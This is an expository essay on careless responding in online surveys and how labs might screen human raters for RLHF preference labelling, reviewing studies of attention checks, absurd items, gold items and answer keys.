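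Brühlmann and colleagues put the share of careless respondents at 45.9%. They recruited Americans through FigureEight, a crowdsourcing site, and paid everyone $0.60, whatever the quality of their answers, for a survey they expected to take ten minutes. It took nearly 17 minutes on average, so the pay came to a little over $2 an hour. The researchers then used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar results, and judged one of the three resulting groups, with 181 people, to be largely careless.

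That group contained everyone who had failed an instructed item, failed an absurd item, or written a poor answer to an open question, and almost nobody else, so the 45.9% is close to a count of people who failed at least one of these three checks. The open question was demanding because it asked for at least 50 words, in complete sentences, about a bad experience with an online shop. Someone could read every item carefully and still not want to write that much for 60 cents.

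The rate of carelessness among the same 394 people varies widely with the definition used. Only 13.2% failed both the instructed item and the absurd item, which is close to the classic estimates, but 59.1% were flagged by at least one of the tools.

Careless responding also depends on the recruitment site. Kay gave the same 27 pairs of opposite statements to 100 people on Connect, 100 on Prolific and 400 on MTurk, and paid everyone $1.15. Opposite statements should correlate negatively, and most pairs did on Connect (21 of 27) and Prolific (23 of 27). On MTurk, 26 of the 27 pairs correlated positively. For example, the correlation between "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk" was −0.56 on Connect, −0.48 on Prolific and +0.46 on MTurk. The exception on MTurk was the pair about being a Democrat or a Republican. Kay suspects that the capital letters caught people's attention, or that workers thought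 their answers might qualify them for later studies.

Kay explains that many careless people stay in one part of the scale. If some people click mostly 4s and 5s while others click mostly 2s and 3s, those who agree that they talk a lot will also tend to agree that they rarely talk. With enough such people in the data, the correlations have the wrong sign. Random clicking can't produce this reversal, because it would push the correlations towards zero.

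The 96.3% is a share of item pairs, so it doesn't mean that 96.3% of the workers were careless. Kay's supplementary figures on individuals are a better guide to how many were. About 48% of the MTurk workers had a positive correlation across their own answers to the pairs, compared with 1% of people on Connect and nobody on Prolific. Kay also asked participants whether they were a large language model. On MTurk, 37% said yes and another 27% answered "English". Everyone on Connect said no.

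Common checks didn't solve the problem. Kay removed people who took less than two seconds per item, gave the same answer to more than half the survey in a row, or failed at least two of the four instructed items. These checks removed 47% of the MTurk sample, but 18 of the 27 pairs still correlated positively. Kay then recruited 600 workers who had completed more than 500 tasks with an approval rate above 95%. Of these, 61% failed the checks, and after Kay removed them, seven pairs still correlated positively and only one was clearly negative. A high approval rate didn't indicate careful work, presumably because many of the people who post tasks approve careless work. Kay deliberately used the lenient limits that an average researcher might choose, so the result doesn't show that stricter screening would fail.

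Some of the most alarming carelessness figures for MTurk also measure other things. Kay cites estimates as high as 97.4%, from a study by Webb and Tangney. Cuskley and Sulik (2024) broke down that study's losses in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers*. Of the 529 initial respondents, 193 were ineligible, 136 failed a quiz on the consent form, and 60 didn't finish. Attention checks removed 16 of the remaining 140, or about 11%, which is again close to the classic estimates.

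There is no general rate of carelessness that a lab hiring raters can plan around, so the lab would have to measure the rate in its own pool.

### A trial of four sets of checks

Agley and colleagues tested whether the choice of checks affects a survey's results. In November 2020 they recruited 1,100 MTurk workers, all with approval rates above 95%, for a survey about alcohol, depression and anxiety, and randomly assigned which checks each worker faced.

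One group faced no checks. A second had to give the phone number they would dial in an emergency and identify a picture of an eggplant. The researchers used these questions to catch automated programs and people pretending to be in the United States, who might call the vegetable a brinjal or an aubergine. A third group faced the Latveria question, the colour question, and a question about schoolwork that instructed them to choose the last option. The fourth group faced all five checks. The researchers ended the survey for anyone who failed, did not pay them, and kept recruiting until each group was full.

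The emergency number and the eggplant removed 55 people. The attention and honesty checks removed 189, about 41% of those who reached a result in that group, and all five together removed 210. The average scores of the people who remained differed as follows:

| Checks | Alcohol (0–46) | Depression (0–27) | Anxiety (0–21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 10.2 | 8.6 |
| Location and automated programs | 12.1 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
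| Attention and honesty | 9.1 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| All five | 9.3 | 7.1 | 6.2 |

On average, workers appeared moderately depressed without any checks, but mildly depressed once the attention and honesty checks were applied. Adding the location questions made no clear further difference.

Agley and colleagues suggest that careless people may tend to choose answers near the top of the scale, or that people who are more depressed, anxious or inclined to drink may also be more careless. A simpler possibility is that careless people click at random, which raises the average because most attentive people score near the bottom of these scales. As a rough calculation, if 41% of the unchecked group would also have failed the attention and honesty checks, those people must have averaged about 14.6 on depression and 11.3 on anxiety to produce the scores in the table. These averages are close to the 13.5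 and 10.5 that random clicking gives. This doesn't rule out real differences in mental health, which the trial had no way to measure separately.

The checks also affected who was left in the sample. Workers who reported being Hispanic made up 19% of the unchecked group but 11% of the group that faced the attention and honesty checks. The trial can't show whether the checks removed careless Hispanic people, people who had lied about being Hispanic, or careful people who found the wordy questions harder in a second language. For a lab, the last group would be false rejections.

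### Careful people who fail

A person can read an absurd item closely and still give the "wrong" answer. Curran and Hauser (2019) asked people to think aloud as they answered such items, including one about being paid by leprechauns. People occasionally agreed with an item and gave a valid reason, much more often with some items than others. According to Goldammer et al. (2024), only three items drew no valid reasons for agreement in either of Curran and Hauser's samples: having been to every country in the world, never having brushed one's teeth, and never having used a computer.

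Other items in these studies could also wrongly flag careful people. A careful person who has been to Latvia could easily misread "Latveria". An American who grew up in India might well call an eggplant a brinjal. Brühlmann and colleagues asked people whether they saw themselves as someone who "did not read this statement", and some will agree as a joke. Kay tried two gibberish items, "I am ffhjhl" and "I am sqnmmp", and expected careful people's answers to be unrelated. The answers correlated at 0.99 on Connect, because people who settle on a way to answer one meaningless statement use it again for the next.

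A lab that recruits from a pool with few careless people will wrongly flag more careful people for each careless one it catches. In the first of the 2024 experiments, with the limit set to flag 5% of careful people, three absurd items caught 47% of those who were careless throughout. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 respondents are careless, the items flag 47 careless people and 45 careful ones. If 459 are careless, as Brühlmann and colleagues' estimate implies, the items flag 216 careless people and 27 careful ones.

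### The dispute over long runs

Researchers disagree about whether long runs and low variability are worth checking. In the 2020 experiment, long runs scored 0.44, no better than chance, and low variability scored 0.35, worse than chance. Goldammer and colleagues concluded that both checks were ineffective.

Denison and Wiernik (2022), in *Careless Response Processes are Heterogeneous*, objected that the experiment's instructions guaranteed its result. The researchers had asked one careless group to choose any answer on half the items, and another to give the opposite of their true answer. Both instructions make a person's answers more varied, so a tool that looks for too little variety will rate these people as careful. People who reverse their answers also aren't careless, because they have to read each item to do so. Denison and Wiernik suggested giving people a goal instead, such as answering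 as quickly as possible while still appearing careful.

The objection is right about the 2020 experiment, but the 2024 ones are harder to dismiss because participants were told to finish quickly without being caught, which left them free to click however they liked. Long runs still did poorly in the first 2024 experiment, scoring 0.64 for people who were careless throughout and no better than chance for those who were careless only at the end. Goldammer and colleagues again advised against using either measure.

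Their instructions may also have favoured that result. A long run of identical answers is the most obvious sign of carelessness, so people trying not to be caught will avoid it. Goldammer and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that long runs come from people who don't mind being caught. The participants in Brühlmann and colleagues' study knew they would be paid, so they had nothing to fear, and nearly 5% of them gave one answer to the entire personality test. Counting runs is therefore a sensible way to find people who aren't hiding their carelessness, and it costs nothing, as Denison and Wiernik point out. Raters who can lose their job for careless work are more like the conscripts who were trying to avoid detection, so a lab should expect counting runs to catch few of the careless ones.

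In all of these experiments, the careless participants were acting careless on request. That takes effort, and they may not behave like a tired person on the two-hundredth item. The accuracy scores are therefore better for ranking the tools than for predicting how many careless people each one will catch.

### Which tools work for preference labels

Preference labelling differs from a questionnaire because each label is a choice between two responses, not part of a scale that measures a trait, and because raters usually see different pairs. So the tools for detecting carelessness that need only one answer at a time transfer most easily.

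Absurd items transfer well to preference labelling. For example, a user might ask how long to boil an egg, with one response giving a sensible time and the other explaining how to check tyre pressure. Such a pair stands out less among real pairs than a question about leprechauns does in a personality test. Raters also have fewer legitimate reasons to answer wrongly, because they are judging a response rather than reporting on their own lives. But the pairs are easier to pass by guessing. A rater who clicks at random gets four right one time in 16, compared with one time in 625 for four instructed items on a five-point scale. Pairs this easy also catch only raters who aren't reading at all.

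Instructional manipulation checks may be even more useful, because raters have to follow long instructions as part of their job. A lab could put an unusual rule in the middle of its guidelines, such as marking down any response that opens with a compliment, and then include a pair of responses where the correct choice depends on that rule.

Response times can also help screen RLHF raters, but the two-second rule doesn't suit this task because it assumes each item is a single sentence. At 250 words a minute, reading two 200-word responses takes about 96 seconds. A careful rater may still decide in ten seconds if the first line of a response contains a fatal mistake. A lab would need to set time limits based on response length and check the times for individual pairs, because an average can hide carelessness in half of the work, as it did in the 2020 experiment.

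A rater who keeps choosing the response on the same side is like a survey respondent who gives a long run of identical answers. If the software shuffles the sides, an attentive rater has about a one in 520,000 chance of choosing the same side for any given 20 consecutive pairs. Shorter runs are weak evidence of carelessness in a long job, because a rater who labels 1,000 pairs will produce about one run of ten or more by chance. This check will miss a rater who alternates sides or always picks the longer response.

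A lab can adapt the contradictory items used in questionnaires by showing raters the same pair of responses twice with the sides swapped. A rater who always clicks left will contradict themselves every time, and one who clicks at random will do so half the time, but one who always picks the longer response will never do so. Contradictions in a questionnaire reveal more because the two statements use different words, so a person has to understand both to answer consistently.

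Personal reliability, item pairs chosen by their correlations, and the variability of answers on a scale don't transfer to RLHF labelling, because they need one person to answer many items about the same few traits. Losing personal reliability matters most, since it was one of the best tools in the experiments. Outlier distance needs everyone to answer the same items. A lab could include shared items in a qualification test or in the paid work, and measure how often each rater agrees with the majority. That would only work if most raters were careful, and it would also flag careful raters with minority views, such as the one who thinks an unpaid worker should keep the laptop.

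Any test format can easily include a question about effort, but raters are least likely to answer it honestly in a qualification test. Only one in ten of the people whom Brühlmann and colleagues classed as careless advised against using their data, even though they knew they would be paid either way. Job candidates have far more reason to hide their carelessness.

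## Why a screening test should resemble the work

Candidates won't admit to carelessness, so a lab has to observe them doing a task. Suppose the job is to compare two summaries of a ten-page lease. One summary gives the notice period as 30 days and the other as 60, and a rater has to find the clause on page seven to know which is right. The lab could screen candidates with an instructed item, such as "select the first option", or with a shorter lease and two summaries that differ in the same way.

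A candidate can pass the instructed item without doing anything like the job. Liu and colleagues make this point about gold items hidden in paid work, where raters who can tell which items are gold can save their effort for those. In a test before the work, candidates know that every item is a test item, so disguise matters less than it does in paid work. But they should have to open the lease and look for the clause to find the right answer.

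The lease test also measures skill, since someone can follow instructions perfectly and still be unable to tell a notice period from a rent review. As with the question about unpaid wages, though, a wrong answer can have more than one cause. If the lab only wants to know whom to admit, it doesn't need to distinguish careless candidates from confused ones, since either fault would spoil the labels. If it is willing to train people, it needs an easier item or two to tell them apart.

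Attention may also depend on the task, so that someone who concentrates on one kind of work drifts through another. If so, a lab that screens raters with questionnaire items would be measuring their attention to questionnaires rather than to labelling. Psychologists have some evidence on this.

### Careful at one task, careless at another

*Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures* (Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 386 people on MTurk and Prolific in the summer of 2020. They answered questionnaires about mood, worry and motivation, then played a game. The questionnaires included four absurd items, such as one asking how much time the person had spent in the last two weeks worrying about the 1977 Olympics, which never took place.

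In the game, players chose 90 times which of three beaches to fish at. The best beach produced a fish 80% of the time and the other two 20%, and every 15 turns a different beach became the best. Players had to answer four questions about the rules correctly before starting. The session took about ten minutes and paid $12 an hour, plus up to 25 cents for doing well.

Zorowitz and colleagues checked the questionnaires and the game separately. They counted people as careless on the questionnaires if they got any absurd item wrong, and flagged them on the game if they chose the best beach 37 times or fewer, which is no better than guessing. 85 people (22%) failed on the questionnaires, but only 26 (7%) on the game.

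The two checks mostly picked out different people. When Zorowitz and colleagues took the most suspicious tenth of the sample on each check, the two lists overlapped by slightly under 40%. Two unrelated lists would overlap by about 10%, so some people seem to be careless in general, but the tendency is weak.

If a lab had used the questionnaires to hire people for the game, it would have hired 18 people who passed every absurd item but failed the game, a figure implied by the paper's sample sizes. It would have turned away 85 people, of whom only 8 to 16 played no better than chance. (The paper gives two different counts of those who failed the game.) If the job requires only playing better than chance, at least 69 of the 85 would have been wrongly rejected. That is a low bar, though, and some of the 69 may have played without paying full attention. Some of those who failed the game may also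 have been trying hard but never worked out the pattern.

It isn't clear why people took more care over the game. Zorowitz and colleagues suggest that it may have been more fun, that participants may expect nobody to check their questionnaires, or that the bonus, which depended only on the game, made the difference. The last explanation is a problem for test designers because a short test can copy only the task's format, and attention may depend on pay instead.

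### Why more data doesn't cure carelessness

The careless participants also produced correlations that were probably spurious. Most people report few symptoms of depression, so careless answers push the average up, as they may have done in Agley and colleagues' trial. In this study, the attentive participants averaged 4.8 on a depression scale from 0 to 21, and the careless ones 10.7. Careless participants also tended to do worse in the game, so depression appeared to go with poor learning. Hypomania and anxiety, which are also uncommon, correlated with almost every measure of play.

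Removing the people who failed the game left this pattern largely unchanged, but removing those who failed an absurd item eliminated the correlations with depression and many of the others. Most of the correlations survived when the researchers removed the same number of people at random, so the smaller sample wasn't the reason.

The researchers also checked whether excluding careless participants had removed a real effect, since depression itself might make people inattentive. In a separate group, patients whom clinicians had diagnosed with depression failed attention checks in 10 of 45 sessions, and healthy volunteers failed them in 6 of 20. These numbers are small, but there is no sign in them that depressed people fail more often.

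Here, false findings generally became more common as the sample grew. Researchers often assume that a large enough sample will cancel out careless answers, which holds when the errors have no consistent direction. But suppose carelessness produces a correlation of 0.15 between two unrelated traits. With 100 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be statistically significant, so the researchers would dismiss it. With 300 people, the threshold falls to about 0.11, and they would report it as a finding.

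The problem extends beyond one fishing game. *Careless Responding* (2024), an article on how careless answers inflate results in psychology, reanalyses data from three high-profile papers whose authors had screened their participants rigorously. Including the careless participants would have made many of the effects larger, some dramatically. The article also reviews studies of paid online samples in two prominent journals and finds that most of the researchers did little or no screening.

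Careless answers can also hide a real effect, as they did in Brühlmann and colleagues' experiment with two online shops. How they change the result depends on whether they fall evenly around the careful answers or mostly to one side.

Preference labels can contain random errors or systematic bias. Careless raters who click at random make the differences between responses harder to detect. Bias has a different effect. Suppose one rater in ten always picks the longer response and the rest have no bias towards length. Between two equally good responses, the longer one will win 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fits those labels will score the longer response about 0.2 higher. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same mix of raters would make the estimate of this gap more precise but would not remove it.

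Zorowitz and colleagues' second study complicates the argument for screening raters on the same kind of task as the work. They gave 393 people different questionnaires and a harder game, after both recruitment sites had tightened their quality controls. This time 14% failed an absurd item. The game and questionnaire checks again agreed poorly about who was careless, yet using either check alone to remove people eliminated the false correlations. Zorowitz and colleagues suggest that a harder game may be more sensitive to carelessness, or that 200 turns gave a steadier measurement than 90. If they are right, a test's difficulty and length matter as well as its resemblance to the work.

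### A practice run before the real thing

Survey researchers have built something close to a mirror-task test. In a survey experiment, they show different texts to randomly chosen groups and compare the groups' answers. People who don't read the text can't react to it, so the text looks less persuasive than it is. *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* (Kane, Velez and Barabas, 2023) proposes a short rehearsal called a mock vignette. Participants read a paragraph of about 140 words on a dry public matter, such as a rule to cut sulphur dioxide emissions from ships. On the next screen, they answer up to three factual questions about it and can't go back to the text. The actual experiment follows in the same format but on a different subject.

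Kane and colleagues tried this with published experiments whose results they already knew. The texts had much larger effects on people who had done well in the rehearsal:

| Experiment | People | Effect among those with no correct answers | Effect among those with three correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument against forgiving student loans | 744 | 4 points out of 100 | nearly 20 points |
| Describing an unemployed man as lazy, not injured | 804 | 8 points out of 100 | 58 points |
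| Four experiments combined | 5,644 | 0.28 standard deviations | 0.76 standard deviations |

In the combined study, each person took part in two rounds, and the researchers paired four mock vignettes with four experiments. In 15 of the 16 pairings, the experiment's effect was larger among people who scored higher on the mock vignette, so the result doesn't depend on one particular vignette. In a separate experiment about a Ku Klux Klan demonstration, people who passed the mock vignette also spent longer on one of the real texts, averaging 68 seconds compared with 28 for those who failed. Across the experiments, people who did well on the mock vignette were between 35 and 68 percentage points more likely to answer a factual question about the real text correctly.

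Scores on the rehearsal are also fairly consistent. People's scores on one mock vignette correlated at 0.60 with their scores on another, although they completed both in the same session. In three of the studies, the researchers let a random subset of participants skip the rehearsal. The effects were much the same with and without it, so it doesn't seem to disturb the experiment that follows.

The researchers put the check first for a statistical reason. Suppose 200 people read an argument against forgiving student loans, another 200 read something neutral, and half of each group supports forgiveness. The argument changes nobody's mind, but it annoys 40 supporters so much that they stop reading. If the researchers then delete everyone who fails a question about the text, they lose those 40 supporters. Support in that group is now 60 out of 160, or 37.5%, compared with 50% in the other group,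 so the argument wrongly appears to have cut support by 12.5 points.

This can't happen if the check comes before the researchers split the sample. Nobody has seen the argument yet, so it can't influence who fails, and the random split divides those who failed about evenly between the two groups. The result then applies only to attentive people, but the comparison is fair.

A lab risks a similar mistake when it deletes raters who fail checks during the work. If some raters spend the day on leases and others on greetings, those with leases will probably tire sooner and fail more checks. Deleting their labels would remove comparisons between legal answers from the data. If all candidates take the same test before the lab assigns any work, their results can't depend on the assignment. The drawback of testing early is that attention changes over time. Kane and colleagues place their rehearsal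 immediately before the experiment for this reason, but a rater might take a hiring test weeks before labelling the thousandth pair.

Some of the benefit seems to come from resemblance. Kane and colleagues compared mock vignettes with instructional manipulation checks in another 9,000 people, and scores on the mock vignettes were slightly more closely related to the size of the effect and to the time participants spent on the experiment's text. The advantage is modest, but instructional manipulation checks are a strong alternative because they also require people to read a passage properly. A one-line instructed item would probably have done worse.

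Like any work sample, the factual questions measure comprehension as well as attention, which raises the risk of rejecting people for the wrong reasons. Non-white respondents generally scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower than white respondents, and older people usually did better than younger ones. Surprisingly, education had no consistent effect. These differences may reflect attention, familiarity with the language of American policy news, or something else. A lab that tests raters on dense text should at least check whether the paid work requires the same kind of reading.

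### Realistic and instructed items for preference labels

Only one of these experiments compared the two kinds of item on preference labels. Liu and colleagues recruited 90 people on Prolific and asked each of them to choose the safer AI response in nine pairs. The prompts included requests for help with bullying a classmate online and smuggling weapons through customs. The researchers had selected two of the nine pairs as gold items, with the help of a reward model, because the answers were nearly certain.

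Half of the raters saw the two gold items as ordinary pairs. The other half saw the same pairs with a sentence added to the prompt that identified the item as an attention check and specified which response to select. All raters knew from the task description that there was an attention check similar in appearance to the other questions. Raters who got both gold items right received a bonus worth half the base pay.

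Liu and colleagues then compared how accurately people judged the other pairs:

| Type of gold item | Accuracy of raters who passed | Accuracy of raters who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The paper concludes that realistic gold items are better at identifying good raters. This fits the argument for resemblance, but the gaps differ by only 4.1 points, and the reliability of that difference depends on how many people passed and failed.

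The averages limit how many people could have failed each kind of item. Liu and colleagues mention seven ordinary pairs but print six, and 45 people answering seven pairs each could not have produced the averages for the instructed items. With six pairs, the averages for the realistic items are possible only if 30 people passed and 15 failed, or the reverse. The first is much more likely, because it would be strange for two-thirds of people to fail items chosen for their obvious answers. The averages for the instructed items fit 2, 9, 14, 21 or 33 failures.

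For any of these splits, a rough calculation that treats every answer as independent gives the 4.1-point difference a standard error of about 6 points or more. The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 8 points in favour of instructed items to 16 points in favour of realistic ones, so the experiment is too small to show which kind works better. It gives firmer evidence that raters who pass two realistic items do better on similar pairs, because the 11.1-point gap is more than twice its standard error.

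The instructed items also had a flaw that has little to do with realism. In one item, the user asked how to use social media to make an ex feel bad. Response 1 advised against it and Response 2 explained how. The added sentence was an instruction to select Response 2, which contradicted the standing instruction to choose the safer response. A conscientious rater could easily have taken the sentence for part of the user's message, chosen Response 1, and failed. Some raters who failed may therefore have been careful, which would narrow the gap between those who passed and those who failed the instructed items. Better-written instructed items might have done as well as the realistic ones.

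Zorowitz and colleagues give another reason to avoid instructed items. They cite several studies in which online participants had grown used to such items and found ways around them, and note that workers discuss common checks on public forums such as Reddit. Realistic items can leak too, but a worker who warns others about "the question with the leases" reveals much less than one who explains how to spot an instruction.

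The Prolific experiment is a limited guide to hiring tests. The gold items were inside the job, at most a few minutes from the pairs they were used to predict accuracy on. The announced bonus gave everyone a reason to look out for them. Liu and colleagues deliberately made the other pairs easy by keeping only those on which a reward model gave the expected answer a probability above 0.9. Even the raters who failed got four out of five right. The gap might grow on harder pairs because skill would matter more, or shrink because careful people would disagree.

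If the split was 30 to 15, keeping only the raters who passed would have raised accuracy on the ordinary pairs from 88.5% to 92.2%, and the lab would have lost a third of its raters. Liu and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the labels, so they couldn't test whether the higher accuracy would have been worth losing those raters.

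## Choosing the test items and the answer key

A realistic test item needs an answer that the lab can defend. In published projects, that answer has come from the researchers' own judgement, from facts that anyone can check, or from a reward model trained on earlier preferences. A lab that chooses a poor source can believe it is selecting careful raters when it is selecting people for their opinions or for making the same mistakes as an old reward model.

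### Easy, hard and contested items

Suppose four people apply to compare chatbot answers about money. Three of them read everything carefully, and the fourth clicks at random. The percentages below are invented, but they show roughly how often each would match the answer key on three types of item:

| Candidate | Easy items | Hard items | Contested items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, knows the subject, shares the test author's views | 98% | 90% | 90% |
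| Careful, knows the subject, holds the opposite views | 98% | 90% | 10% |
| Careful, new to the subject | 98% | 55% | Depends on their views |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Easy items test attention, because almost anyone who reads them will do better than someone clicking at random. Hard items test skill, and a careful newcomer may score barely better on them than someone clicking at random. Contested items select raters who agree with whoever wrote the test. A careful rater with the opposite views does far worse on them than someone who answers without reading.

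It isn't always obvious which type an item is, especially to the person who wrote it. A lab can find out by asking four or five people who know the job to answer each item alone and write down a reason. When these people agree, the item is easy if newcomers also get it right and hard if newcomers get it wrong. When they disagree, they should compare reasons. If someone missed a detail, such as a wrong date, the item is hard. If they have all read everything and still disagree, the item is contested and the lab should drop it.

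Liu and colleagues print several pairs that would fail this check. In one, a user asks, "What is the history of the bed?" Both responses start with simple platforms, move on to medieval canopies, and end with modern adjustable beds. Two careful people could easily choose differently, so a lab would learn nothing about either person from their choice.

### The researchers' own labels

The simplest way to make an answer key is for the researchers to do some of the labelling themselves. OpenAI did this in 2022 for InstructGPT, and Ouyang and colleagues describe the selection in unusual detail. Some customers' prompts were sensitive, which shaped the four criteria:

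| What candidates did | How the team judged it | Approximate cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged prompts and responses that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as violent, sexual or political ones | Agreement with the researchers' flags | 75% |
| Ranked several responses to a customer's prompt by overall quality | Agreement with the researchers' rankings | 75% |
| Wrote their own responses to sensitive prompts that called for nuance | Average grade from the researchers, from 1 to 7 | 6 |
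| Named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech | The researchers' judgement | None |

OpenAI used the last criterion because it wanted a team that could recognise offensive content about many groups, but it could not legally hire people by demographic group. The cut-offs were flexible, and the researchers made the final choice subjectively, using anonymised results.

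Most of this screening closely mirrored the labelling work. Successful candidates went on to rank responses, record whether they contained content such as sex or violence, and write example answers, all of which they had done in some form in the test. A rater who ranked responses carelessly would probably have fallen below 75%.

Ouyang and colleagues looked for 75% agreement with researchers' rankings when they screened raters for InstructGPT, and even a careful candidate might miss that cut-off. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, which they cite for comparison, researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If researchers agreed no more often on the InstructGPT rankings, a typical member of the team would have fallen just short of the cut-off. The test items may have been clearer than average, which would make 75% a fairer requirement. But if the people who write the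 answer key often disagree with each other, a candidate who scores 70% may simply have different tastes.

For the helpful and harmless assistant that Bai, Jones and colleagues described in 2022, Anthropic chose raters by spot-checking crowdworkers' writing instead of scoring their labels against a key. The team did this because people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model seemed to have better judgement about its responses. Anthropic's researchers agreed with these workers' preferences only about 63% of the time. This method doesn't require raters to share the researchers' opinions about particular responses, but it doesn't test labelling, so it can select people who write lively messages but barely read the replies.

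A lab can also use a trial batch of real work as the test. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) had three raters judge each of 600 model outputs, used 17 items labelled by an author as a reference, and admitted 56 raters. A trial batch resembles the job as closely as possible, and the lab may be able to use some of the labels afterwards. But an ordinary batch contains many contested items, which the lab would have to leave out of the score.

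Any key based on judgement also depends on the instructions given to raters. InstructGPT's raters had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If a user asks for a glowing review of a restaurant they have never visited, one response might write the review and another might offer to help with an honest one after the user has eaten there. The first response is better under the training instructions, and the second is better under the evaluation instructions. A lab that changed its instructions but kept its old key would reject candidates for correctly following the new instructions.

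Detailed instructions are also a good source of test items. OpenAI's evaluation guidelines told raters that a summary should not add details missing from the original, and that "football" should not automatically mean American football. They also said that if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the response should reject the premise instead of answering that "it's not totally clear". A pair built around one of these rules has a right answer even if some raters dislike the rule, and the lab can cite the rule if a rejected candidate complains.

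Researchers' labels are less useful when the raters are specialists. Labs hire attorneys because they know more law than the typical AI researcher, so if a researcher and an attorney disagree about two answers on employment law, the attorney is probably right. A lab hiring attorneys should ask two or three of them to answer each item separately, and keep only the items where they give the same answer for the same reason.

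### Agreement is not correctness

Researchers who can't write a reliable key can instead select the raters who agree with each other. Agreement is easy to calculate, but raters can agree on a mistake.

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) looked for MTurk workers who could evaluate computer-written summaries. Candidates were in the United States and had completed more than 1,000 approved tasks, with an approval rate of at least 99%. The qualification test began with training, in which candidates read definitions and examples of six qualities: whether a summary was understandable, free of repetition, grammatical, coherent, faithful to the article, and focused on its most important points. They then explained the instructions in their own words and judged three summaries, answering yes or no for each quality. The researchers had written the answer key for these 18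 judgements. The last summary also included an attention check that specified the response to give.

Of the 200 candidates, 62 failed the instructed item, despite excellent approval rates. Another 112 passed it but made more than one mistake against the key. If Zhang and colleagues had relied on the instructed item alone, they would have admitted 138 people instead of 26.

The 26 then received an hour of work, scoring 40 summaries from 1 to 10 on how well each captured the important points. The 12 who finished joined the pool. This second stage tested persistence more than quality, since finishing was the only requirement. One of the 12 submitted most of the tasks in less time than it would take to read the articles at 130 words a minute, and often disagreed with the others. Finding these 12 cost $514, or about $43 each.

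In the job itself, workers compared summaries with a reference summary and scored how much of the information in each also appeared in the other. Eight people from the pool completed all 30 sets. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Alpha was 0.534 among the eight and 0.080 among 276 workers who met the basic requirements but had not taken the test. Practice may explain some of the difference, because the untested workers completed only about two sets each. However, filtering those workers by reading time and the number of sets they had finished hardly changed their score.

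The researchers then compared the tested workers' scores on 50 questions from the job with experts' scores. The rank correlation was 0.03, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be fairly strong in either direction. GPT-4's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.83, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.96.

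A mismatch between the test and the job may partly explain this. In the test, workers judged whether a summary was good, but in the job they judged how much two summaries had in common. A worker can learn to recognise a coherent, faithful summary without learning what counts as the same information. If most workers counted two summaries as matching when they covered the same topic, and the experts required the same facts, the workers would agree with each other but not with the experts.

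Test designers also need to check that experts agree with each other before using their answers as a key. When three researchers did the same 40 ratings as the workers in the second stage, the highest kappa between any two of them was 0.268, compared with 0.55 for the best-matched pair of workers. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that the workers were good. It could equally mean that there is no right answer to whether a summary deserves a 6 or a 7 for importance. Items without a right answer don't belong in a test, even if workers rate them consistently.

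### Facts that anyone can check

Test items about checkable facts avoid most of these difficulties. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied how well AI training methods perform when human work is unreliable. They rushed their workers to produce mistakes but still wanted people who were trying, so they screened the workers.

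One group of workers wrote responses to 15 requests, spending one to two minutes on each. Ye and colleagues mixed in three more requests in the same format:

| Request | Answers accepted |
|---|---|
| How many letter Rs there are in "strawberry" | Anything containing "3" or "three" |
| What someone who charges $12 an hour earns for 50 minutes of babysitting | Anything containing "10" or "ten" |
| What to cook with eggs, tomatoes, salt and oil | Anything that uses the ingredients and has at least two steps |

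These look like ordinary chatbot requests, and a person can answer all three without special knowledge. The recipe request shows that a checkable item can be open-ended, since the key accepts an omelette or a shakshuka but not a careless line like "make some eggs". A computer applying the second rule literally would also accept "$100", but Ye and colleagues told workers that they would check the answers by hand. They also asked workers to tell them if a judgement was wrong, which is an easy way to find mistakes in the key.

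Chatbots of the time were known for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", so that question may also have caught workers who pasted it into one. Current chatbots would answer all three questions correctly. Ye and colleagues banned outside help, but a lab can't easily enforce such a ban on people working at home. Candidates could use a chatbot to cheat on any kind of item, especially simple factual questions.

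Questions about easy facts are also a weak test of skill. Ye and colleagues quote one worker who described "random forest", a machine learning method, as a forest, usually in nature, that doesn't appear on maps. This worker had presumably passed the screening questions about counting Rs and the babysitter's pay, since the screening was meant to remove low-quality responses. The explanation reads like an honest attempt by somebody who had never heard of the term.

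A second group compared pairs of responses, and their screening items were three preference pairs. Workers had to get all three right before starting 50 paid comparisons. Their instructions were to choose the more honest and helpful response.

In the first pair, the user asks for the most likely source of water that needs its salt removed. One response says a sea and the other says a lake. This is an ideal easy item because the responses differ only in whether the answer is right.

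The third pair is about how a 50-metre race affects a person's pulse and breathing. The correct response says that both increase, but it is clumsily written. The other response is longer and smoother, but says that breathing doesn't change. A worker who skims for good prose will choose the wrong one. This makes the pair a better test than the one about salt water, although both pairs depend on a fact that most adults know.

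The second pair is more doubtful. The user asks how to compute the area of a circle with a radius of 5. One response gives only the answer, 25π, and the other gives the formula and works through it. Workers had to choose the worked solution. An attentive worker has a reason to do so, since the user asked how to compute the area. But both responses are correct, and someone who likes short answers could reasonably prefer the first. Workers had to get all three pairs right, so that preference alone was enough to exclude someone.

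A worker who guessed at random would get all three pairs right one time in eight. A worker who always chose the longer response would pass the circle pair but fail the race pair, and one who always clicked on the first response would fail the circle pair. Three pairs can rule out some lazy strategies if the researchers vary the position and appearance of the correct answers.

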